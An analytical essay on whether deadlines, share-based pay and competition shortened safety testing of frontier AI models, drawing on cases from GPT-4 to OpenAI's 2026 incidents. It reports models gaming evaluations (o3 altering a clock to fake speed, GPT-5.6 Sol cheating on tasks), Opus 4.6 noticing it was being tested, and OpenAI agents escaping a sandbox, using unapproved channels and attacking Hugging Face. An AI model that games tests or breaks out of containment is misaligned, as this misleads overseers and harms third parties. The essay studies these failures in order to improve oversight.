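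### Can staff judge whether their own company's model is dangerous?

Employees have more direct influence when a company asks them to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. One threshold in Anthropic's safety framework was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the automated tests that their results could no longer rule out this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

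Sixteen people answered a survey question about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible, explaining that several of them had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task. After these conversations, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model had reached the threshold.

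METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this was not quite accurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also identified several ways in which the survey could have made the model look less capable:

- **The answers.** The lowest one available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who saw a 45% chance and someone who saw a 1% chance would have given the same answer.
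- **The wording.** The survey told staff that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- **The follow-up.** Anthropic questioned only people whose answers implied more danger. They may have found it harder to stand by those answers in a conversation than in a survey.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. It agreed that the risk was very low, though the survey alone would not have convinced it. It relied mainly on its own tests and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a whole field of research.

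Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, had raised a similar objection when the system card came out. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes him warning of groupthink and "professional/social pressure". Neither Ó hÉigeartaigh nor METR named pay as a source of bias, although employees paid partly in shares would normally have a financial interest in the outcome.

In this case, staff had little to gain from saying "unlikely". Crossing the threshold would not have blocked the release outright. It would have required stronger security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that the model's own goals did not pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic wrote such a report anyway and published it within days of the launch. A "yes" might have made the company finish the report before the launch, probably causing a short delay.

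Honest error may be a bigger problem than pay. The same 16 people estimated that the model had increased their productivity by 30% to 700%. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced developers thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. Such mistakes would make a model look more capable than it is, so they could have offset some of the biases in the survey.

Anthropic has since moved towards other evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for automating AI research. In September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking how much of its research AI does and promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Claude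 led 26% of that work by then, up from almost nothing in January.

Outside evaluators don't have the same financial interest as employees, but competition limits what they can tell the public. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

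### Don't shares reward patience too?

Employees with shares lose money if a faulty model damages the company. If a fault cut the value of Anthropic by 20%, someone with $44m of shares would lose almost $9m, about as much as they would lose from a two-year delay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a worker who owns the equipment will look after it even when the pay for output is high, whereas one who uses the employer's equipment may wear it out. By the same reasoning, employees who own shares have a motive to protect the company's reputation.

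Shares give executives more reason to be careful than they give engineers, because most employees own a very small part of the company. At the listing price, $44m of shares was about 0.003% of Anthropic, so a mistake that cost shareholders $1bn would cost an employee with that holding about $29,000. A founder with $20bn of shares would lose about $13m. Anthropic advertises salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers, so an engineer deciding whether to repeat a test may reasonably care more about the next promotion than about the shares.

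How soon employees can sell their shares also affects how much testing they want. Most newly listed companies make employees wait three to six months to sell, but Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the annual results. An employee who sells the full 45% before a fault comes to light bears only 55% of the loss. Under the stopping rule, if a fault would destroy 20% of the company's value, that employee would want 4.4 weeks of testing, while a shareholder who never sells would want 6.8 weeks.

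Options can encourage more risk-taking than shares, but the difference is small for most of Anthropic's early staff. Their options let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, so if the share price falls from $83, they lose almost as much as shareholders do. Recent hires have more incentive to take risks if their options are worth little unless the price rises.

Some employees have put safety ahead of their shares. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, but he kept his shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Resigning usually means giving up unvested shares, but we can't tell from his resignation alone how much he lost.

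Several early Anthropic employees also signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to lead an effort to pace AI development, including Nicholas Joseph, who is responsible for training the company's models. Early employees have the most to lose if the share price falls, so their support suggests that money did not determine their views. But signing was a much smaller sacrifice than Kokotajlo's, because they kept their shares and were asking for a slowdown that would also bind their rivals.

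Wealth may also make it easier for staff to object. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, his shares were most of what he owned and he could not freely sell them. An Anthropic employee who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can refuse to approve a test, lose the job and still pay the mortgage. Selling early therefore reduces an employee's stake in the company's future but makes it easier to leave. Recent hires are probably the least free to object, because most of their shares have not vested and they have little savings.

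## Which AI releases had their testing cut short?

We can tell whether pay and deadlines have hurt testing only by looking at particular releases. Developers rarely say how long they tested a model, so some of the evidence comes from journalists' interviews with anonymous employees. The Washington Post described a rushed launch at OpenAI in a 2024 article that the Sun Journal republished. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported testers' concerns about a later model, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises that article.

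Other figures come from companies and testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives companies' survey answers on the longest time they had allowed an outside tester. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists test periods that companies and testers had published up to April 2026. An AI model did most of that research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

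| Model and release | Reported testing time | Source | Company's reply or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | The Decoder | OpenAI gave the same figure |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for tests of catastrophic risk | Sun Journal | OpenAI "didn't cut corners" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Three to five weeks for the longest outside test | Future of Life Institute | Google called the March version experimental |
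| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers, at least 15 days for METR | The Decoder, miclchen | Automation makes testing faster |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | More than five weeks for the longest outside test | Future of Life Institute | xAI says outside tests ended before broad internal use |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | A week or less for the UK government's testers | miclchen | Anthropic acknowledged the short notice |
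| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Three working days for the UK government's testers | miclchen | Anthropic published the figure |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Eight days for SecureBio | miclchen | OpenAI published the dates |

These figures are hard to compare because the GPT-4 figure includes OpenAI's own work, while most of the others count only the time one outside group had. A week of outside testing may follow months of testing by the company.

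### Did GPT-4 really get six months?

Critics usually compare later releases with GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts to test it that month and released it in March 2023. OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing it, partly because it feared that a race between developers would lower safety standards.

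GPT-4's six months of testing seem to have been useful. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person who told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months in. A team with one week would probably have missed them. But testers must have spent some of those two months inventing tests that later teams could reuse, so comparing GPT-4's six months with a later model's one week overstates how much less careful testing became.

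On 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft began offering the public a chatbot in its Bing search engine that ran on an early version of the model. The chatbot insulted some users and told a New York Times journalist that it loved him, and Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, introduced the chatbot by saying "the race starts today", a day after Google announced a competing product. The remark is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, although Nadella was also promoting a product. OpenAI's caution did little to slow Microsoft, its main investor, which had the same model and its own reasons to launch.

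### GPT-4o: one week for some of the tests

The evidence of haste is strongest for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet a launch date the company's leaders had set. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

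A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously on the company's behalf, confirmed that the tests were done in a single week, so the only dispute is whether that was enough time. He said it was, but admitted that the schedule was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

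OpenAI had prepared for the tight schedule. In April the representative and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

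This fallback is a sensible precaution because the company can keep its launch date without releasing a model that fails. But it works only if a week is long enough to find the fault and for the advisers to understand it.

That single week was also only part of the testing. According to miclchen, citing the system card, outside red-teamers began working with versions of GPT-4o in early March, about ten weeks before the launch. They continued until late June, six weeks after it. OpenAI published the system card in August.

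In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, allege that Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reports. The new date was one day before Google presented its Gemini models, and the parents say the change cut months of planned testing to seven days, according to PPC Land. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation and adds another, that Altman overruled his safety team.

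If Altman did move the date because of Google, this is a clear case of competitive pressure. But the 2026 complaint is not fully independent evidence, because it relies partly on the same anonymous quotation about the launch party that The Washington Post published two years earlier. The Post attributed the shortened testing to a date set by OpenAI's leaders and did not link that date to competition with Google. Launching a day before Google's event fits the allegation, but companies also choose such dates for publicity. Internal messages about why OpenAI chose 13 May would be much better evidence, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to get them.

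It is also uncertain whether running the same tests for longer would have prevented the harm the Raines describe. The shortened tests covered catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and employees expected GPT-4o to pass them. Another month of these tests would have revealed little about how the model treats a suicidal teenager over hundreds of conversations.

OpenAI had seen a hint of this other danger. In the system card, it described early testers whose language suggested an emotional bond with the model, and it called for more long-term study of the effects. A later launch would have given OpenAI time for that study but would not have guaranteed that anyone did it.

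### Did o3's testers have days or weeks?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Some testers of o3, a model designed to reason through problems before answering, said they had only days and that the work was less thorough than before. OpenAI released o3 five days after the article appeared.

METR had longer to test o3. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR put it at three weeks, as The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* also reports. The two may have counted from different starting points. Either figure is at least twice the week METR had with an early version of GPT-4.5 before its release two months earlier.

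METR still considered the time "relatively short". Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had connected o3 only to simple tools and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. The results may therefore have made o3 look safer than it was.

Some o3 testers also examined checkpoints, versions of the model saved before training is finished. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that this was bad practice because a company could then release a model it hadn't tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final model. It also said in the system card that outside testers had received launch candidates as well as earlier versions, though METR's results came from the earlier ones.

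The newspaper's sources gave two explanations for the hurry. One was that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The other, which Windows Central quotes from a person with knowledge of the tests, was that "there is more demand for" the technology. Demand would be a reason to hurry even if OpenAI had no competitors. The sources are anonymous, and testers may not know why managers chose a date, so this evidence can't show which explanation mattered more.

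### Can automation make a short test thorough?

OpenAI's main defence was that it had automated much of its testing. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. For o3, OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate versions, then ran a final round on the launch candidates. The days between the final version and the launch therefore covered only the last part of the testing.

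Automated tests can also run in parallel. To measure o3's hacking ability, OpenAI had the model attempt more than 100 challenges 16 times each, for a total of over 1,600 attempts. Running them one after another could take weeks, but with enough computers the whole set takes little longer than the slowest attempt.

OpenAI used far more computing power to test the safeguards of GPT-5.6, released in 2026. It reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects). That would take one A100 about 80 years, but 10,000 of them could finish in less than three days.

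Calendar time is therefore a poor measure of automated testing. In the stopping rule, automation raises k, the productivity of each week's testing, so a developer can finish sooner with less risk remaining. OpenAI's defence is sound, but only for faults that the existing tests can detect.

METR's work on o3 shows why people still need time to examine test results. In one task, METR asked the model to make a program run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 instead tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the clock so that the program appeared to finish almost instantly. An automated score would have rated these attempts as excellent, and running the test more times would have repeated the error.

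This problem had grown by the time METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to find the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated so often that the answer depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
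| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. It concluded that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. A few more days with the same tests would hardly have helped, because METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer access gives outside testers time to design tests for a particular model, fix errors in them and run them again. This reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers, so the company might also benefit. But its staff have to supervise the testers for longer, and it may have to delay the launch.

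Another slow method is to give a model extra training in a dangerous subject and then test it, which shows what a determined misuser might achieve. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had done them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed standard for these tests and that it documented its methods openly. For o3, it did train special versions, including one that would not refuse dangerous requests. Without refusals, testers can more easily measure the model's existing knowledge, but this doesn't show what training on a specialist's data could add.

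### When OpenAI overruled its testers

Even with enough time, testing doesn't help if a company disregards what its testers find, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update made the model so eager to please that it praised terrible ideas and encouraged people's anger and delusions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the decision the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its automated tests had looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery to weigh against the favourable results, so it released the version users seemed to like. It later described this as the wrong call.

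Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the company cut testing short. This case is closer to the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which rewards favour whatever an employer can measure. OpenAI could count how many users preferred the update, but it had only a few people's impressions that something was wrong.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had also been more likely to return each day. More frequent use is worth money to OpenAI even without a rival, though it also keeps people from switching to one. OpenAI did not mention competition in its explanation, which is more convincing than most company statements because OpenAI admitted a specific error. The company may still have left out other reasons for releasing the update.

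### What does a late or missing report prove?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, Google's name for a system card, until 16 April. The first version was short and gave little detail about dangerous abilities. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety and hadn't published a card because the release was experimental, but the label made little practical difference to users.

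Google's later documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for three models from that spring and counted Gemini 2.5 Pro's among the most detailed available, although all three had gaps. A company that had skipped its tests would have struggled to produce such a report, so the delay is better evidence that Google left publication until after launch than that it neglected testing.

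In a survey, Google told the Future of Life Institute that its longest outside test before deployment lasted between three and five weeks. But when it described the testers' access, it named a preview version dated 6 May, six weeks after the public began using the model. So at least some of the testing Google counted as pre-deployment must have happened after the first public release.

Doshi also told TechCrunch that Google was launching models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry. This suggests that competition was a reason for the pace of releases, but doesn't show that it shortened any particular test.

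Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. In it, the company reported that Grok 4 had outscored human experts on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, a result outsiders would have wanted to know at launch.

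xAI reported the longest outside test of any company that answered the survey question, at more than five weeks. It also said that all outside tests had finished before broad internal use. These claims may be true, but xAI didn't name the testers, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm that the tests took place.

Grok 4 launched with some ordinary faults. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes answered "MechaHitler", a name from a scandal that week involving an earlier version. When they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's views first. xAI corrected both problems within days. Tests for dangerous abilities would not necessarily include such questions, but a little more ordinary use before launch might have exposed the faults. The public evidence does not show whether a rival, a financial deadline or carelessness was responsible.

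### Have weeks become days?

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before releases than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They did not name the models or companies. Charnock and colleagues had already written in January that outside testers usually got days rather than weeks, though some recent evaluations had lasted longer.

METR's published periods at OpenAI offer the best check on this, because the tester and the company stay the same. The main source is miclchen:

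| Model | Release | METR's testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | two weeks |

The time METR had to test OpenAI's models grew for a year and then shrank somewhat. SecureBio's testing time rose during 2026, from eight days for GPT-5.5 in April to 19 days, from first access to final report, for GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn. These figures do not support a claim that OpenAI has steadily cut outside testing.

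Anthropic's figures fit the testers' complaint better. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week in early 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch that September, and Anthropic acknowledged the "very rapid turnaround". The institute had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, about six of them working days, and three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

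The published figures could still omit the worst cases, because miclchen could include only tests whose length someone had disclosed. A company has little reason to disclose that a tester had only two days. Testers may also be unable to complain openly. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

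Adequate testing also takes more time as models improve. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, using a newer set of tasks, was more than 11 hours. Someone has to design and check these longer tasks, so a week of testing that was adequate in 2025 may be too short now, even if the company hasn't cut the time.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of the largest risks. METR had 17 working days between first receiving GPT-5 and delivering preliminary results, and SecureBio had 15 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6. The code's figure is a rule of thumb, though, and a tester repeating familiar tests on a slightly improved model may need less time.

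Opus 4.6 is also the clearest case of an outside assessment that did not happen for lack of time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo thought its usual experiments would reveal little about how the model behaves outside tests. Better experiments would have taken a long time to develop. Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

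This is strong evidence that a test was cut short, and better than an anonymous complaint, because Anthropic published it in the system card. The company learned that an outside group needed more time to answer an important question, and it launched without the answer. That doesn't show the release was unsafe, since Anthropic had done its own broad alignment assessment. Anthropic did not say whether the reason was a rival, a financial target or confidence in its own tests, so the case is weak evidence about the cause.

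Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that testing periods are short because companies admit testers voluntarily. A company that can choose whether to admit testers can also set their deadline, and it need not act on what they find. Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that outside testers had been unable to verify that GPT-5.5 was safe to release and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to them. More testing time would have solved only the first problem, since OpenAI could still have ignored the findings.

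Some testers now think the number of testing days before release is the wrong measure. METR had already recommended testing before widespread internal use, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argued in July 2026 that outsiders should test models even earlier, during training. A year before, OpenAI had let its staff use GPT-5 widely before the outside safety tests were complete, according to its answers to the Future of Life Institute. Even 20 working days of testing before release would not address the risks from that earlier use.

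## Did release deadlines contribute to OpenAI's 2026 security incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, the New York Times reported in an article republished by DT Next. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

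This case offers the most direct evidence that a launch schedule affected how an AI company tested its models. The timeline below relies mainly on the New York Times article and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dates of the September pause come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees warn executives about poor monitoring |
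| Late May | An internal team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and delays its Astra model |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
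| 28 September | OpenAI says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

### What happened in July?

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the allegations in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. They took control of at least one of Hugging Face's machines and copied some of its private code. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own internal systems.

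OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. In an August letter to Altman, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI only worked out that its models were responsible after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In May, its staff saw agents communicating through an unapproved channel. In June, an alert led staff to the same activity, but they decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later admitted that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Mowshowitz writes in *What Happened* that after discovering an earlier breach, the company had repaired the damage and continued training the same models.

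### Would more time have prevented the attack?

A later launch date would have made the July test safer only if OpenAI had used the extra time to strengthen the sandbox and the monitoring. The agents escaped during an evaluation, so extending the same testing would have given them more time to escape.

The stopping rule leaves this danger out because it treats testing as harmless. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, each week of testing in a weak sandbox carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $1,000m of damage. If the developer pays half of that, the danger adds $5m to its expected cost for each week of testing. Suppose also that the developer can remove the danger by strengthening the sandbox first. With the other numbers unchanged, these are the longest delays it would accept in order to do so:

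| Situation | Longest delay to strengthen the sandbox | Weeks of testing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No rival, no reward | 4.9 weeks | 6.4 |
| Reward for finishing only | 1.4 weeks | 3.7 |
| Rival only | 0.5 weeks | 2.0 |
| No rival, no reward, all harm counted | 13.2 weeks | 9.2 |

In this example, having a rival leads the developer to cut testing by about two thirds and the preparation time it will accept by nine tenths. Preparation time falls further because each week of it sets the developer back more when a rival is waiting, and because a shorter test leaves fewer weeks of danger to protect against. Time pressure may therefore harm the preparations for a test more than the test itself, and an outsider who counts testing days would miss this.

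The employees' account fits that pattern, since they complained about monitoring, not about the length of the tests. As further evidence, the attorneys general's letter quotes a Reuters report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company often ran several evaluations at once, at high speed, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Reuters also found that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Automation lets OpenAI run many tests in parallel, but people cannot review the results any faster, so it becomes easier to miss an agent that is misbehaving.

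Other causes had little to do with release deadlines. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards to see what the models could do without them (Fortune, 2026). A tester with no deadline would have had the same reason to do this, because testers learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses to try. Removing the safeguards made a secure sandbox more important.

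OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. When their intended tools did not work, some agents looked for weaknesses in their environment instead, and some then received rewards for completing the task. In one case, an agent copied the answer it was supposed to work out and earned full credit. Delaying the launch would have fixed this only if someone had noticed the problem and used the time to retrain the model.

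Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested another explanation, that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure everything the models could do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face ‘is indicative of the times’*). This may explain why the sandbox was too weak, but it is a poor excuse for the missed warnings, because by late May OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission.

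Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have been the easiest way to prevent the attack, because it would have taken a decision rather than months of extra work. There is no public account of why the on-call staff let the test continue. They may have misjudged the alert. They may also have known that executives wanted the tests finished quickly, so stopping one could have looked like a career risk, as asking for more time does in Austin's model of software deadlines.

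OpenAI's experience after the attack gives reason to doubt that more time alone would have been enough. By late September, it had spent two months strengthening its security and had paused some training. Its latest model still got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. OpenAI was still under time pressure, since it launched Astra during those two months, but it had far more reason to be careful than in the spring.

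The deadline probably contributed to the weak monitoring, because executives reportedly gave it as their reason for continuing. The evidence doesn't show that the attack would have been avoided without the deadline.

### What do the employees' emails leave open?

The New York Times saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns. Its article doesn't quote the executives' answer, and it is not clear whether its reporters read that answer or heard about it from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

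If anything, OpenAI's reply makes the account more credible. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. The article does not report that OpenAI denied the exchange. Pusateri also said that OpenAI kept improving its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", which comes close to admitting that those practices had fallen behind its models.

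Even if the account is accurate, the article doesn't specify what monitoring the employees asked for. A person watching every test might have stopped the July attack on the first day, but an extra automated alarm might have made no difference, since OpenAI received an alert in June and carried on.

It is also unclear whether the model mainly responsible for the attack had a launch date. The attorneys general called it a "pre-release model" in their letter, which suggests OpenAI intended to launch it, but by late August Axios was describing it as an internal-only research model. If OpenAI never planned to sell it, deadlines could have affected the July test only indirectly, by getting staff used to testing quickly with too little supervision.

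The largest gap in the evidence is why the release date mattered. Releasing a model "on time" could mean releasing it before a rival, before a round of fundraising or simply when the company had planned. The emails are therefore good evidence of hurry, but they do not help to distinguish competitive pressure from a reward for finishing. Joshua Saxe, an executive at the security firm Abundant Security, told the newspaper that OpenAI seemed to have focused more on beating its competitors than on securing its systems. This was an outsider's impression rather than an account of how executives set a particular date.

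Some of OpenAI's security problems had no obvious connection with a launch. Outside researchers found flaws that could have exposed employees' internal messages and customers' private chats, and they said OpenAI was slow to take their reports seriously. This suggests that OpenAI had neglected security more generally while growing quickly, which delaying one launch by a few weeks would not have changed.

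### Did other companies have the same problem?

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. After California sued, Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI company had identified.

Similar failures at other companies make it less likely that one set of OpenAI executives, or one launch date, was the main cause. They don't rule out competition as a cause, because all four companies compete with each other and could all have hurried because of it. But a shared technical problem would produce the same pattern. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain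 the models through written instructions. Even a company with no deadline could find that these methods don't work well enough.

Google's advertising income makes fear of running out of money an unlikely reason for it to test models in a weak sandbox. One company's incident is limited evidence, but it suggests that a developer can make this mistake without being short of money.

OpenAI seems to have had the most trouble. The New York Times counted about a dozen cases in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach organisations or otherwise misbehaved, the largest known number at any company. Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, blamed "very bad security" and sloppy training there, though he thought other companies were not much better. The count may exaggerate the difference between companies, because it depends on how hard each one has looked for such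 cases, and journalists, outside investigators and several states were pressing OpenAI to search.

### What does California's lawsuit say about haste?

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and continued tests despite evidence that its security could not contain the models. It also says that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

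These opening allegations are about speed in general and do not identify a launch date OpenAI was trying to meet, a rival it feared or a payment that depended on finishing. The state could win without proving any of these, because its two legal claims are that OpenAI engaged in unfair or misleading business practices and created a public nuisance. A court could find that the tests were unsafe without deciding why OpenAI ran them that way.

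The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also called the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the warnings from May and June support him. But a company can overlook a foreseeable danger because it is hurrying, careless or mistaken about the evidence, so his allegation adds little evidence that deadlines contributed.

The figure of 80 incidents in coverage of the lawsuit comes from OpenAI's own count. The company told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean that the agents carried out 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the state responds by pointing to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

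California is asking a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, far too little to affect a launch decision at a company valued at more than $1 trillion. The court could count the violations differently, and giving up profits could cost OpenAI much more.

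Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could lead to a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other before trial. The emails between the employees and the executives, the launch schedule and the records of the decision on 27 June would fill many of the gaps in the newspaper article. If the case settles, the public may never see these documents. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding detailed information, while OpenAI says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

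### Why does the release date matter less than it seems?

The July attack harmed a company that was not using the model involved. METR had warned in January 2025 about this kind of danger from models that have not been released. It compared AI developers to researchers who study dangerous pathogens, who have to take strong security precautions long before anyone uses their work.

Neither a minimum testing period before release nor even METR's proposed checkpoint, a test before widespread internal use, would have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's testing itself caused the damage. A company could test a model for six months and still have started too early if its sandbox was not ready on the first day.

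METR's other recommendations fit the case better. It urged developers to forecast their next models' capabilities and to avoid building any model their safeguards can't handle. It also called for closer monitoring inside companies and much stronger protection of whistleblowers. The OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring had no effective way to raise their concerns further within the company, and the public did not hear about those concerns until two months after the attack.

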